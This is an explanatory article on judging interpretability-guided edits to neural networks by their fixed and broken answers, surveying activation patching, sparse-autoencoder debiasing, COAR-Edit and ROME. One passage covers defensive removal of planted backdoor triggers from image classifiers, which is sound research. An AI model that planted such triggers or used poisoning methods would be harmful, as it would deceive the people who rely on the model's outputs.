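# How to judge interpretability-guided model edits by the errors they fix

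## What is edited and how fixed and broken answers are counted

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Some researchers also use it to repair models. They look for the internal components that seem responsible for a mistake, change them, and ask the model the same questions again. An interpretability-guided edit is a change to components that an analysis of the model's internals has linked to a behaviour. The usual evidence for such an edit is a set of mistakes the model no longer makes, sometimes with a small rise in accuracy. Judging that evidence requires knowing what the researchers changed and how many correct answers became wrong.

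### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes it as the channel that connects all the layers. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. Researchers can therefore treat the stream's final state as a sum of contributions and ask how far each one pushed the model towards a given answer.

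Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains many attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The heads in a layer compute independently (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*), so a researcher can switch one off and leave the rest running. The feed-forward block works on each token separately and is made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a value that depends on how well the residual stream matches a certain pattern, and adds its own fixed vector scaled by that value.

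A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model in terms of neurons. Researchers therefore also work with directions, which are vectors in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes while it runs). They hope that a property such as truthfulness corresponds to movement along one direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns many directions, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the activation vector has entries. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from these directions, with a penalty that keeps most of their coefficients at zero for any one input. Each learned direction is called an SAE feature, and a good one responds to a recognisable pattern, such as mentions of food.

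In the convolutional image classifiers below, the components are filters, small units that each respond to some visual pattern.

### Finding components and changing them

The most direct way to pick out a component is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two cases. If the output doesn't change, the information was elsewhere,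 and the researcher moves on to the next layer or position.

Patching requires a separate run for each component, so a large model needs many runs. Attribution methods estimate the effects with less computation. Many use gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if a component changed slightly, and these can be misleading when the actual edit is large. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used regression instead. They zeroed a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier, recorded the model's score on an image, and repeated this 100,000 times with different random subsets. They then fitted a linear regression that gives each filter an estimated effect on that score. On new subsets, the regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true effects, compared with 0.34 for the best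 alternative method, which tests filters one at a time.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the answer the model is generating will be correct. They train one probe at each layer and see which does best. Zhang and colleagues consider probing weak causal evidence because a probe can succeed using information that the model never uses.

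A researcher can ablate a chosen component by replacing its output with zero or with its average value. Kadem and Zheng note that the average keeps the activations closer to those of a normal run. Steering adds a chosen direction, multiplied by a strength, to the activations while the model runs, or sets an SAE feature to a chosen value. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over examples that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples that show the opposite. Steering lasts only while it is applied, whereas a weight edit changes the stored parameters and so persists. Zhang and colleagues describe one form of weight edit, a short training run confined to part of the network, with one objective for the new behaviour and another that penalises changes to the old.

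Each of these edits has an adjustable setting, such as the number of heads to ablate or the steering strength. Researchers choose this setting by trying different values on a discovery set, which should share no questions with the held-out test set used to score the result.

### The two-by-two table

An edit can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. To count both changes, the researcher has to score the same questions by the same rule before and after the edit. For example, on an invented test of 1,000 questions, a model might start at 80% accuracy, and an edit might fix 10% of its errors and break 2% of its correct answers.

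| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before the edit (800)** | 784 still correct | 16 broken answers |
| **Wrong before the edit (200)** | 20 fixed errors | 180 still wrong |

The fix rate, *f*, is the share of initial errors that the edit fixes, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The break rate, *b*, is the share of initially correct answers that the edit breaks, here 16 out of 800, or 2%. The net gain is fixed errors minus broken answers, divided by the number of questions. In this example, 36 answers switched between right and wrong, but the net gain is 4 out of 1,000, which raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, from 80.0% to 80.4%.

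Research on models that revise their own or each other's answers uses other names for these quantities. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls them correction and corruption rates, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls them recovery and harm rates. Neither study changes a model's internals, but the same arithmetic applies to any change when answers can be compared before and after it.

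It runs as follows. Let *p* be the initial accuracy and *N* the number of questions. The model starts with *pN* correct answers and (1 − *p*)*N* errors. The edit fixes a share *f* of the errors, which is *f*(1 − *p*)*N* questions, and breaks a share *b* of the correct answers, which is *bpN* questions. Subtracting and dividing by *N* gives

net gain = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*.

The gain is positive when (1 − *p*)*f* exceeds *pb*. For any edit that breaks something, this is the same as

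*f*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

In the invented example, *f*/*b* is 5 and the threshold is 4, so the edit raises accuracy slightly. If the model started at 90% accuracy and the two rates stayed the same, the threshold would be 9. The edit would fix 10 errors, break 18 correct answers and lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

The threshold rises steeply with the model's accuracy. Reitich gives it as 3 for a model at 75% accuracy and 19 for a model at 95%. At 95%, even an edit that fixed every error would lower overall accuracy if it broke more than one in 19 correct answers.

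An edit can lower accuracy even when its fix rate is higher than its break rate. Reitich gave the language model Llama 3.2 another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the problems again. It corrected 32 of its 81 errors (40%) and lost 114 of its 419 correct answers (27%), so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The fix rate was about 1.5 times the break rate, but it needed to be 5.2 times the break rate for accuracy to stay the same (own calculation).

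Accuracy totals alone don't show how many answers were fixed and how many were broken. Reitich works through a published result in which GPT-4 was asked to revise its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and went from 191 correct to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the revision could have fixed none and broken eight, or fixed all nine and broken 17.

The share of test answers that were correct before the edit also matters. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on models that complete computer code. The researchers zeroed the attention heads whose patterns best predicted right or wrong completions, and tested each edit on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct predictions, on a task of predicting line endings. This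 test sets initial accuracy at 50%, where the threshold is 1 and an edit helps if it fixes more answers than it breaks. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the same edit would help only if its break rate was below about 9% (own calculation), and the break rate can't be worked out from the net gain alone.

### One error, a class of errors, or overall accuracy

Net gain is the right measure when the aim is a more accurate model, but some edits have a different aim. Shah and colleagues define a model edit as a change that has a large effect on target examples and a small effect on reference examples that should stay as they are. In one experiment the target was a single photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The classifier had mistaken a ballpoint pen for a keyboard, and zeroing three filters corrected the error. Shah and colleagues then corrected every misclassified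 image in the validation set, using a separate edit for each, with a median drop in accuracy of 0.2%. The validation set holds 50,000 images, so a typical edit caused a net loss of roughly 100 correct answers (own calculation). That loss may be acceptable if the one error matters enough, but it makes such edits unsuitable for raising accuracy.

When an edit targets one named error, it is useful to report whether the edit fixed that error and what else it changed. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes a perfect repair of a bug in how the language model Llama-3.1-8B compares decimal numbers, made by transplanting attention patterns at a single layer. A perfect score on that bug does not show how often the edit breaks correct answers elsewhere.

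An edit meant to repair a class of errors should be judged by its fix rate on errors of that class that weren't used to design it, and by its break rate on similar correct answers. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest correctly. They subtracted a single direction from the residual stream at the point of the error. In Llama-3.3-70B this flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus during integration by parts; in Phi-4 it flipped almost none. On correct solutions in Llama, the same subtraction changed none of the 72 correct plus signs but broke correct minus signs. The edit seems to push against minus signs in general, so anyone using it would need to know beforehand which ones were wrong. They scored the sign itself,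 in a replay of the model's own solution, which is a weaker result than correcting the final answer.

An edit can improve a model's accuracy on one group of images while lowering its overall accuracy. Shah and colleagues edited a classifier of celebrity portraits to fix its poor performance on one group. Accuracy on that group rose from 47% to 85%, but accuracy on the full test set fell by 5%. A similar edit to a classifier of bird photographs raised accuracy on its worst group from 64% to 83% with no such loss in overall accuracy.

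Edits meant to raise overall accuracy often fix and break only a few answers. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, steered a small model's attention heads along directions associated with correct reasoning in an arithmetic puzzle, and compared its answers to 256 test problems with and without steering. One version fixed five answers and broke four, another fixed five and broke three, and a third fixed three and broke seven. The first version's net gain is 0.4 percentage points (own calculation), the same as in the invented example, but it comes from only nine changed answers, and chance alone could easily produce it.

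*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) measured all of these goals together and found that meeting one did not ensure meeting the others. He showed a small language model one of its failures and let it rewrite its own instructions. These edits were to text, but the same measurements would suit edits to components. Over 27 rewrites, the model repaired the failure it had seen 52% of the time, against 27% for its other failures. Failures in the same category as the one shown improved hardly more than failures in other categories. Overall accuracy fell by 19 points, because the rewrites fixed 28% of 37 errors and broke 31% of 143 correct answers. He then planted faulty rules in the instructions, so that many errors had a common cause. The fix rate was much the same, at 25% of 84 errors, but the rewrites broke only 11% of 96 correct answers, and accuracy rose by 5.4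 points. He recommends reporting the three results separately.

### What a repair is supposed to show

Researchers can agree on every count in the table and still disagree about what the counts mean. Some treat a repair as a test of an explanation. If a researcher claims that a component causes an error, and changing the component removes the error, the claim has passed a test it might have failed. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to judge its insights by the concrete decisions and interventions they make possible. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretation at its best finds the root cause of misbehaviour and allows direct debugging.

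Others think a repair can work without a correct explanation. Agarwal and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a behaviour with causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not predict where weight edits would succeed. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the analysis behind it was right.

A more pessimistic view is that internal signals are better for detecting errors than for repairing them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations, and it separated dangerous from harmless medical cases almost perfectly. Their most successful edit fixed 19 of the 79 dangerous cases the model had missed and broke 4 of the 65 it had caught.

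Which view fits a result depends on four questions. Do the edited components cause the errors, or would changing other components have worked as well? Is a small gain larger than chance would produce? Did the researchers choose the edit using the same questions that they scored it on? Does the gain persist under a different benchmark or scoring rule? Anyone who treats a repair as support for an explanation needs a good answer to all four. An engineer who only wants fewer errors can skip the first question but still needs answers to the other three. If the gains disappear under those checks but probes still detect the errors, there is a strong case for using interpretability to detect errors rather than repair them.

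## The view that repairing an error tests an explanation

An explanation of a mistake implies a way to fix it. If a language model misjudges decimals because certain neurons bias it towards another way of reading numbers, silencing those neurons should improve its answers, and silencing other neurons should not. An explanation that nobody tests by editing the model can stay plausible for a long time, because a long list of components will usually contain some that look relevant.

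How much a successful repair should count depends on how likely it would have been if the explanation were wrong. Write *E* for the explanation and *R* for the repair. Bayes' rule gives

P(*E* | *R*) / P(not *E* | *R*) = [P(*E*) / P(not *E*)] × [P(*R* | *E*) / P(*R* | not *E*)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a repair has an 80% chance of working if the explanation is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. The ratio is then 16, and a successful repair raises the probability of an explanation that started at even odds to 94%. If nearly any edit of the same size would have removed the error, the ratio is close to 1 and the repair provides almost no evidence for the explanation. A repair therefore supports an explanation most when researchers have named beforehand the components involved, the errors that should disappear and the answers that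 should stay the same.

Orgad and colleagues reach a similar position by considering practical use. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives", and they count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise. They grade such work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests the action's results. They argue that a demonstrated application is also evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour and is not a by-product of one method of analysis.

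For actions that change a model's output, Orgad and colleagues ask for four kinds of evidence. The edit should beat ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Intervening on the named components should produce the predicted change. The finding should carry over to other inputs, random seeds, architectures or model sizes. The effect should also be specific, meaning that the named components account for the behaviour better than alternatives do and the edit leaves unrelated behaviour intact. The comparison with prompting measures usefulness more than truth, since a well-written prompt can work better than an edit even when the explanation behind the edit is correct. The other three bear directly on the likelihood ratio. Orgad and colleagues describe surgical edits as not yet fully practical, and say that many lines of research still lack decisive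 evidence that interpretability methods outperform the alternatives.

### Repairs that rest on a description in words

The approach took shape in 2024. That October, the research organisation Transluce presented Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons are active while a language model answers and lets the user switch them off. Monitor relies on a catalogue describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Choi, Huang and colleagues released at the same time with *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). The descriptions let users search for neurons by topic. A second language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, wrote them, and on automated measures they were about as good as a human expert's.

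Transluce used Monitor to study a well-known mistake, in which the model tends to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Some of the neurons involved had descriptions that matched "bible verses", which suggests that the model may be partly reading the decimals as verse numbers, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. If so, switching off those neurons should help the model answer correctly.

On 1,280 decimal comparisons, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% after Transluce zeroed 500 neurons matched to "bible verses". Zeroing random neurons left accuracy between 54% and 57%. The gain is about 270 answers, so the edit must have fixed at least 47% of the initial errors (own calculation). We can't work out the break rate from the totals. Transluce also tried a combined edit, for which its figure gives 79% and its text 77%. That discrepancy is small compared with the 21-point gain from the verse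 neurons alone, but a flaw in the set of comparisons bears on all of these figures.

This is good evidence that the 500 neurons matter to the mistake, but weaker evidence that they matter because they represent Bible verses. That is partly because random neurons are an easy control to outperform. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that zeroing 1,408 random neurons in the same model changed accuracy on each of four benchmarks by less than two percentage points. Serious damage appeared when 11,392 were zeroed. Zeroing 500 random neurons should therefore do very little, so Transluce's control rules out the idea that any small disturbance helps, but leaves open whether another set of number-related neurons would have worked as well.

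A rival explanation also fits the result, since dates, section numbers and software versions all put 9.11 after 9.8. A neuron that responds to any pair of numbers joined by punctuation might be described as "bible verses" because verses happened to be common among the texts used to describe it. Zeroing that neuron would improve the comparisons even though the description was too narrow. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to test inputs for which they predict different results, or compare the effect of zeroing the verse neurons with that of zeroing an equal number of active neurons whose descriptions mention dates or versions.

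Transluce itself warned about overfitting, which is a clear risk when an interface lets people try one group of neurons after another until the answer comes right. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce, a letter from the founders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a model that had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The commenter found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, and guessed that "rs" had activated them as the abbreviation for rupees. When those neurons were suppressed, the model correctly answered two. This result fits the guess, but it covers only one question. The commenter reported no count of other groups tried and no tests on other words, and a model that answers with small whole numbers will sometimes give the right one by chance.

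In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set up a harder test, using a fault they had introduced themselves. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the right answer perfectly, and nothing in the training data favored classifying by profession rather than gender. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

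Their repair method, called SHIFT, uses SAE features and has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's success on the biased training set, and keep the features with large effects. This gave a circuit (a set of components that together account for a behaviour) of 67 features.
2. Read the features one at a time. Marks and colleagues looked at the passages from a large general text collection that activated each feature most, and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
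3. Set the 55 irrelevant features to zero.
4. If wanted, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data, to restore skill that the ablation damaged.

The effect in the first step is the difference between two runs. If *m* measures how badly the classifier does on a text *x*, the effect of a feature *a* is *m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*). Marks and colleagues estimated this difference from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

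The result tests the explanation because SHIFT never uses a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Someone with labelled examples of both could find the harmful features by trial and error, but here a person chose which features to remove based only on their interpretation of what each one meant.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
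|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

All the figures are for the balanced set, where a classifier that does not use gender should score about 50% on gender. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier performs worst. Concept bottleneck probing is a competing method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a list of concepts.

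SHIFT raised profession accuracy by 26.6 points, so it fixed at least 70% of the initial errors (own calculation). After the ablation, the classifier was trained further on data in which gender still perfectly predicted profession, yet gender accuracy fell again, from 54.0% to 52.0%. If the ablation had only weakened the gender signal, the classifier could have learned to rely on what remained.

The "feature skyline" is a reference point that uses labels from the balanced set, which SHIFT does not use. Marks and colleagues used that set to measure which 55 of the same 67 features contributed most to predicting gender, then ablated those 55. Profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with SHIFT, but accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. On this evidence, people who read the features without labels chose at least as well as a procedure that used labels.

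Any two choices of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43, and two random choices would share about 45 on average (own calculation). Some of the agreement between SHIFT and the feature skyline therefore comes from the size of the edit. The main comparison doesn't include removing 55 features drawn at random from the circuit, which would show how much reading the features added. A random draw would also keep 12 features, but they might not be the right ones to keep.

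Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, supply part of the missing comparison. They turned SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing SAEs, with a language model in place of the human reader. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before).

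The original SHIFT result scores 0.86 by that formula before further training, and the neuron skyline scores 0.44 (own calculation). Karvonen and colleagues scored many SAEs both with and without a language model filtering the features by meaning. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81, so SAEs that did well with the filter generally did well without it. Selecting features by their measured effect therefore accounts for much of the ranking. The correlation doesn't show whether the filter raises or lowers scores overall, and the language model's judgments agreed only moderately with human labels. Even so, the result weakens the idea that successful debiasing requires someone to understand the features.

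Karvonen and colleagues also built a test of specificity. They trained a separate classifier for each of several related classes, ablated the features most relevant to one class, and measured how far the accuracy of that class's classifier fell compared with the others. If the chosen features represent one class, only its classifier should lose accuracy. The correlation between scores with and without the language-model reader was higher on this test, at 0.88.

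The choice of component mattered a good deal in the original experiment. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. The choice also mattered in a separate experiment on grammar, where they kept a small circuit running, set everything else to average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. For matching verbs to their subjects, fewer than 100 features preserved most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half.

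Yet people can read only part of the computation. In one of these grammar tasks, Marks and colleagues kept the circuit small enough to annotate by hand, at 86 components. The circuit follows a sensible procedure, detecting whether the subject is singular or plural and carrying that information past the words in between, but it accounted for just 21% of the model's performance. An edit based on such a description tests the described part, so a repair can succeed while the rest stays unexplained.

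### Repairs that rest on a measured effect

Shah and colleagues explain an error without descriptions, by listing each component's effect as estimated by a regression on random ablations. The regression predicts a score equal to the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any wrong class, so a positive score means a correct answer. Their repair method, COAR-Edit, uses the estimated effects to edit the model.

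It starts with a set of target images *T*, whose answers should change, and a set of reference images *R*, whose answers should not. For each component *i* it compares the average effect on the two sets:

*t*ᵢ = [μᵢ(*T*) − μᵢ(*R*)] / √(σᵢ²(*T*)/|*T*| + σᵢ²(*R*)/|*R*|).

Here μᵢ is the mean of the component's estimated effects over a set of images, σᵢ² is their variance, and |*T*| and |*R*| are the numbers of target and reference images. This is the statistic from an ordinary two-sample t-test. A strongly negative value marks a component that hurts performance on the target images more than on the reference images. To fix errors, COAR-Edit zeroes the *k* components with the lowest values. The researcher chooses *k*, for instance by trying several values on separate data. To make the model worse on the target images, COAR-Edit zeroes the *k* components with the highest values.

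Separate repairs of misclassified ImageNet images used this method, and each typically lost up to about 100 correct answers. If these losses added up, correcting ten errors would lose up to about 1,000. The losses would probably be concentrated among images that resemble the repaired ones. When Shah and colleagues corrected a pen that the classifier had taken for a keyboard, the scores that changed most, up or down, were for images with similar visual features, including other pen-like objects. The classifier uses the filters they zeroed for many images besides the one they repaired.

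The perfect success rate counts against single-error repairs as evidence for an explanation. The method could be applied to any misclassified image and always found a set of filters that worked, so its success can't separate good explanations from bad ones. The classifier has thousands of filters, and the researcher can keep adding them to the edit until the answer flips. With a single target image, the variance over *T* is also zero, so the t-statistic doesn't account for how effects vary between target images. Some of the "errors" are mislabeled images, where the classifier was right and the repair makes it wrong.

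The regression's success in predicting the effects of new random ablations is better evidence, because those predictions could have been wrong, and many were partly wrong. Shah and colleagues used COAR-Edit to test whether the estimates were good enough to guide edits at all, and they say that zeroing components is probably not the most effective kind of edit.

Their experiments on whole classes of images are more demanding, because the edit has to work on images that were not used to design it. In one, they tried to make the classifier worse. Zeroing eight filters cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while preserving overall accuracy and causing no visible damage to other classes. The same edit also worked on two altered versions of ImageNet, one made up of sketches. Their account of which filters recognise fences predicted how to break that ability as well as how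 to repair it, as such an account should.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues introduced the fault themselves, as Marks and colleagues had done. They trained a small classifier on images in which half the aeroplanes carried a blue square. The classifier learned to rely on the square, and adding it to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They then gave COAR-Edit ten images, each with and without the square. Zeroing the 25 filters it selected, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84%, recovering 90% of the loss (own calculation). Accuracy on images without the square changed by no more than one percentage point.

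They also edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which people can fool by writing a misleading word on an object. They chose which components to edit using artificial examples of this trick, and the edit raised average accuracy on those examples from 51% to 89%. On photographs of objects with real written labels, average accuracy rose from 54% to 86%. These photographs differed from the images used to choose the edit, so the result shows the kind of transfer that Orgad and colleagues ask for.

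Later work applied the idea to vision transformers, image models built from the same kinds of blocks as language models. Researchers in this area commonly judge an edit by its *reliability*, *generalisation* and *locality*. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) defines reliability as whether the edited model gives the right answer for the example being corrected. Generalisation means that the correction extends to similar examples, which corresponds to the fix rate on errors that weren't used to design the edit. Locality means that unrelated answers stay the same, so an edit with good locality has a low break rate.

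Huang, Zhao and Huang (NeurIPS 2025) argued in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* that earlier methods, which came from work on language models, edited the wrong part of the model by changing the feed-forward blocks. They found that attention has more influence on a vision transformer's predictions. Their method identifies the attention heads most responsible for a wrong answer and removes the features those heads contribute. It then learns a matrix that adjusts the image's representation to balance correcting errors against leaving unrelated predictions alone. They report better generalisation and locality than existing methods on several real-world datasets and editing benchmarks.

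Success with this method supports their account of attention only indirectly, because the method makes two repairs. The removal step tests whether the chosen heads caused the error, but the learned matrix is a second repair that could make up for a poor choice of heads. Comparing the chosen heads with random ones, without the matrix in either case, would test the removal step alone.

*V-SEAM* (2025) uses a comparison of that form for models that answer questions about images. The researchers ranked attention heads by whether they helped or hurt the right answer, then compared removing the ten most harmful heads with removing ten at random. In another experiment, they rescaled heads instead. Edits based on heads found with one question set, GQA, improved accuracy on two other benchmarks, and did slightly better than edits based on heads found with those benchmarks' own data. This would be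 surprising if the choice of heads merely reflected quirks of GQA.

### Checking the location against the alternatives

The CVPR paper *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an explanation separately from the repair. It deals with image classifiers that rely on something they shouldn't, such as a logo that an attacker has planted in the training images. It assumes that the researcher has at least one affected image and a clean version of it, so the fault is already known and the analysis is only needed to find which layer to edit.

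The edit treats a layer as a memory that turns an input pattern, the key *k*, into an output pattern, the value *v* = *Wk*, where *W* is the layer's matrix of weights. Let *k*\* be the key that the affected image produces and *v*\* the value that the clean image produces. The edit changes the weights to

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ,

and chooses the vector Λ so that *k*\* now gives something close to *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that the layer already handles, and its inverse keeps the change away from directions that those keys use heavily. Most old associations should therefore survive. The classifier already responds correctly to the clean image, so the edit only has to send the affected image down the same path.

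To choose a layer, Yang and colleagues move gradually from the affected image to the clean one and use gradients to divide the resulting change in output among the features of each layer. The total is the same in every layer, so the layers can be compared. They then weight each layer's share by how closely it aligns with the direction of the edit, and pick the layer with the highest score. After editing that layer, they measure again and may pick a different one. They stop when the model gives nearly the same output for the affected and clean images, or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a fixed amount.

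The results for planted logos compare this method with fine-tuning and with always editing the final layer. Attack success is how often the classifier assigns an image with the logo to the attacker's chosen class.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 attack success (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
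| Fine-tuned, 20 clean images | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Final layer edited, 1 clean image | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Located layers edited, 1 clean image | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Located layers edited, 20 clean images | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes. On both collections, one clean image was enough to remove most of the attack, and with 20, accuracy fell by at most about 0.2 points. With a single clean image on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, more than with the final-layer edit, so editing the located layers wasn't better on every measure.

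Yang and colleagues also tested a natural case, using photographs of skin lesions. Some of the harmless lesions had coloured patches beside them, and the classifier had learned to associate the patches with harmless lesions. Before the edit, it was right on 87.5% of the images with patches and 61.5% of comparable images without them. After the edit, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. Overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%.

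The gap between the two groups fell from 26 points to 1.5, as the explanation predicted. Nearly all of the drop came from new errors on images the classifier used to get right. In a table of fixed and broken answers, those images would count heavily against the edit, even though the classifier had been right about them for a bad reason and would have misjudged a dangerous lesion with a patch beside it. A repair can confirm an explanation and still break many answers, so a researcher testing an explanation this way has to say in advance which answers should get worse.

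The supplement to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* tests whether the method chooses the best layer to edit. Yang and colleagues edited each layer separately, ranked the layers by the result, and found that their method had picked the best one in 80% of cases for an architecture with eight layers, 80% for another with 16, and 50% for a third with 12. A random guess would be right 12.5%, 6% and 8% of the time (own calculation). The percentages are rough, because the test covered only five models of each of the first two architectures and two of the third. But the test is still the right one, because it compares the chosen layer with every alternative.

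The best layer to edit also varied with the dataset and the fault, so no fixed rule would have identified it every time. But editing the final layer, as earlier methods do by default, removed most of the errors without any analysis of where the fault lay. On CIFAR-10, this cut attack success from 99.94% to 2.57%, while editing the layers identified by localisation cut it to 1.34%. With a different logo, the figures were 4.49% for the final layer and 0.65% for the localised layers. Localisation therefore accounts for at most about 1.2 percentage points of the improvement in the first case and 3.8 in the second, and some of that may come from being free to edit more than one layer.

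## The view that a repair can work without a correct explanation

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, always editing the final layer removed most of a planted fault without any analysis of where the fault lay. Some researchers would expect such repairs to be common, which would make most repairs weak evidence for the explanations behind them. They can point to edits that succeed in places the analysis had not identified, and to blind searches that raise accuracy without any explanation.

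### Edits that succeed where the analysis did not point

The best-known evidence concerns factual recall. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether researchers can use causal tracing, which scores a layer in three steps, to choose which layer to edit.

1. Run the model on a prompt about the location of the Space Needle and record the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". In their example it is 0.923.
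2. Add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about. The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but patch in activations from the clean run at one token and a few neighbouring layers.

The score is how far the probability recovers:

tracing effect = *p*(true answer | noised subject, restored activations) − *p*(true answer | noised subject).

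Hase and colleagues divided this by the total drop in probability, so that 1 means full recovery, and used the largest value across the prompt's tokens as the layer's score.

They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer so that a prompt produces a new answer. ROME's developers had used tracing results, averaged over many facts, to choose which layer to edit. The new answer is always false, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Edit success is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

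rewrite score = [*p*after(new answer) − *p*before(new answer)] / [1 − *p*before(new answer)].

If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at layers with high tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers they tried, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

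Part of this is a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and goals, where the choice of layer explained less of the variance, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%. The ceiling is the important result for judging repairs, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at the layer an analysis picked is no evidence for the analysis.

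Hase and colleagues suggest that editing the "wrong" layer can work because an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may also be less precise than it looks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts and located it at layers 16, 12 and 20.

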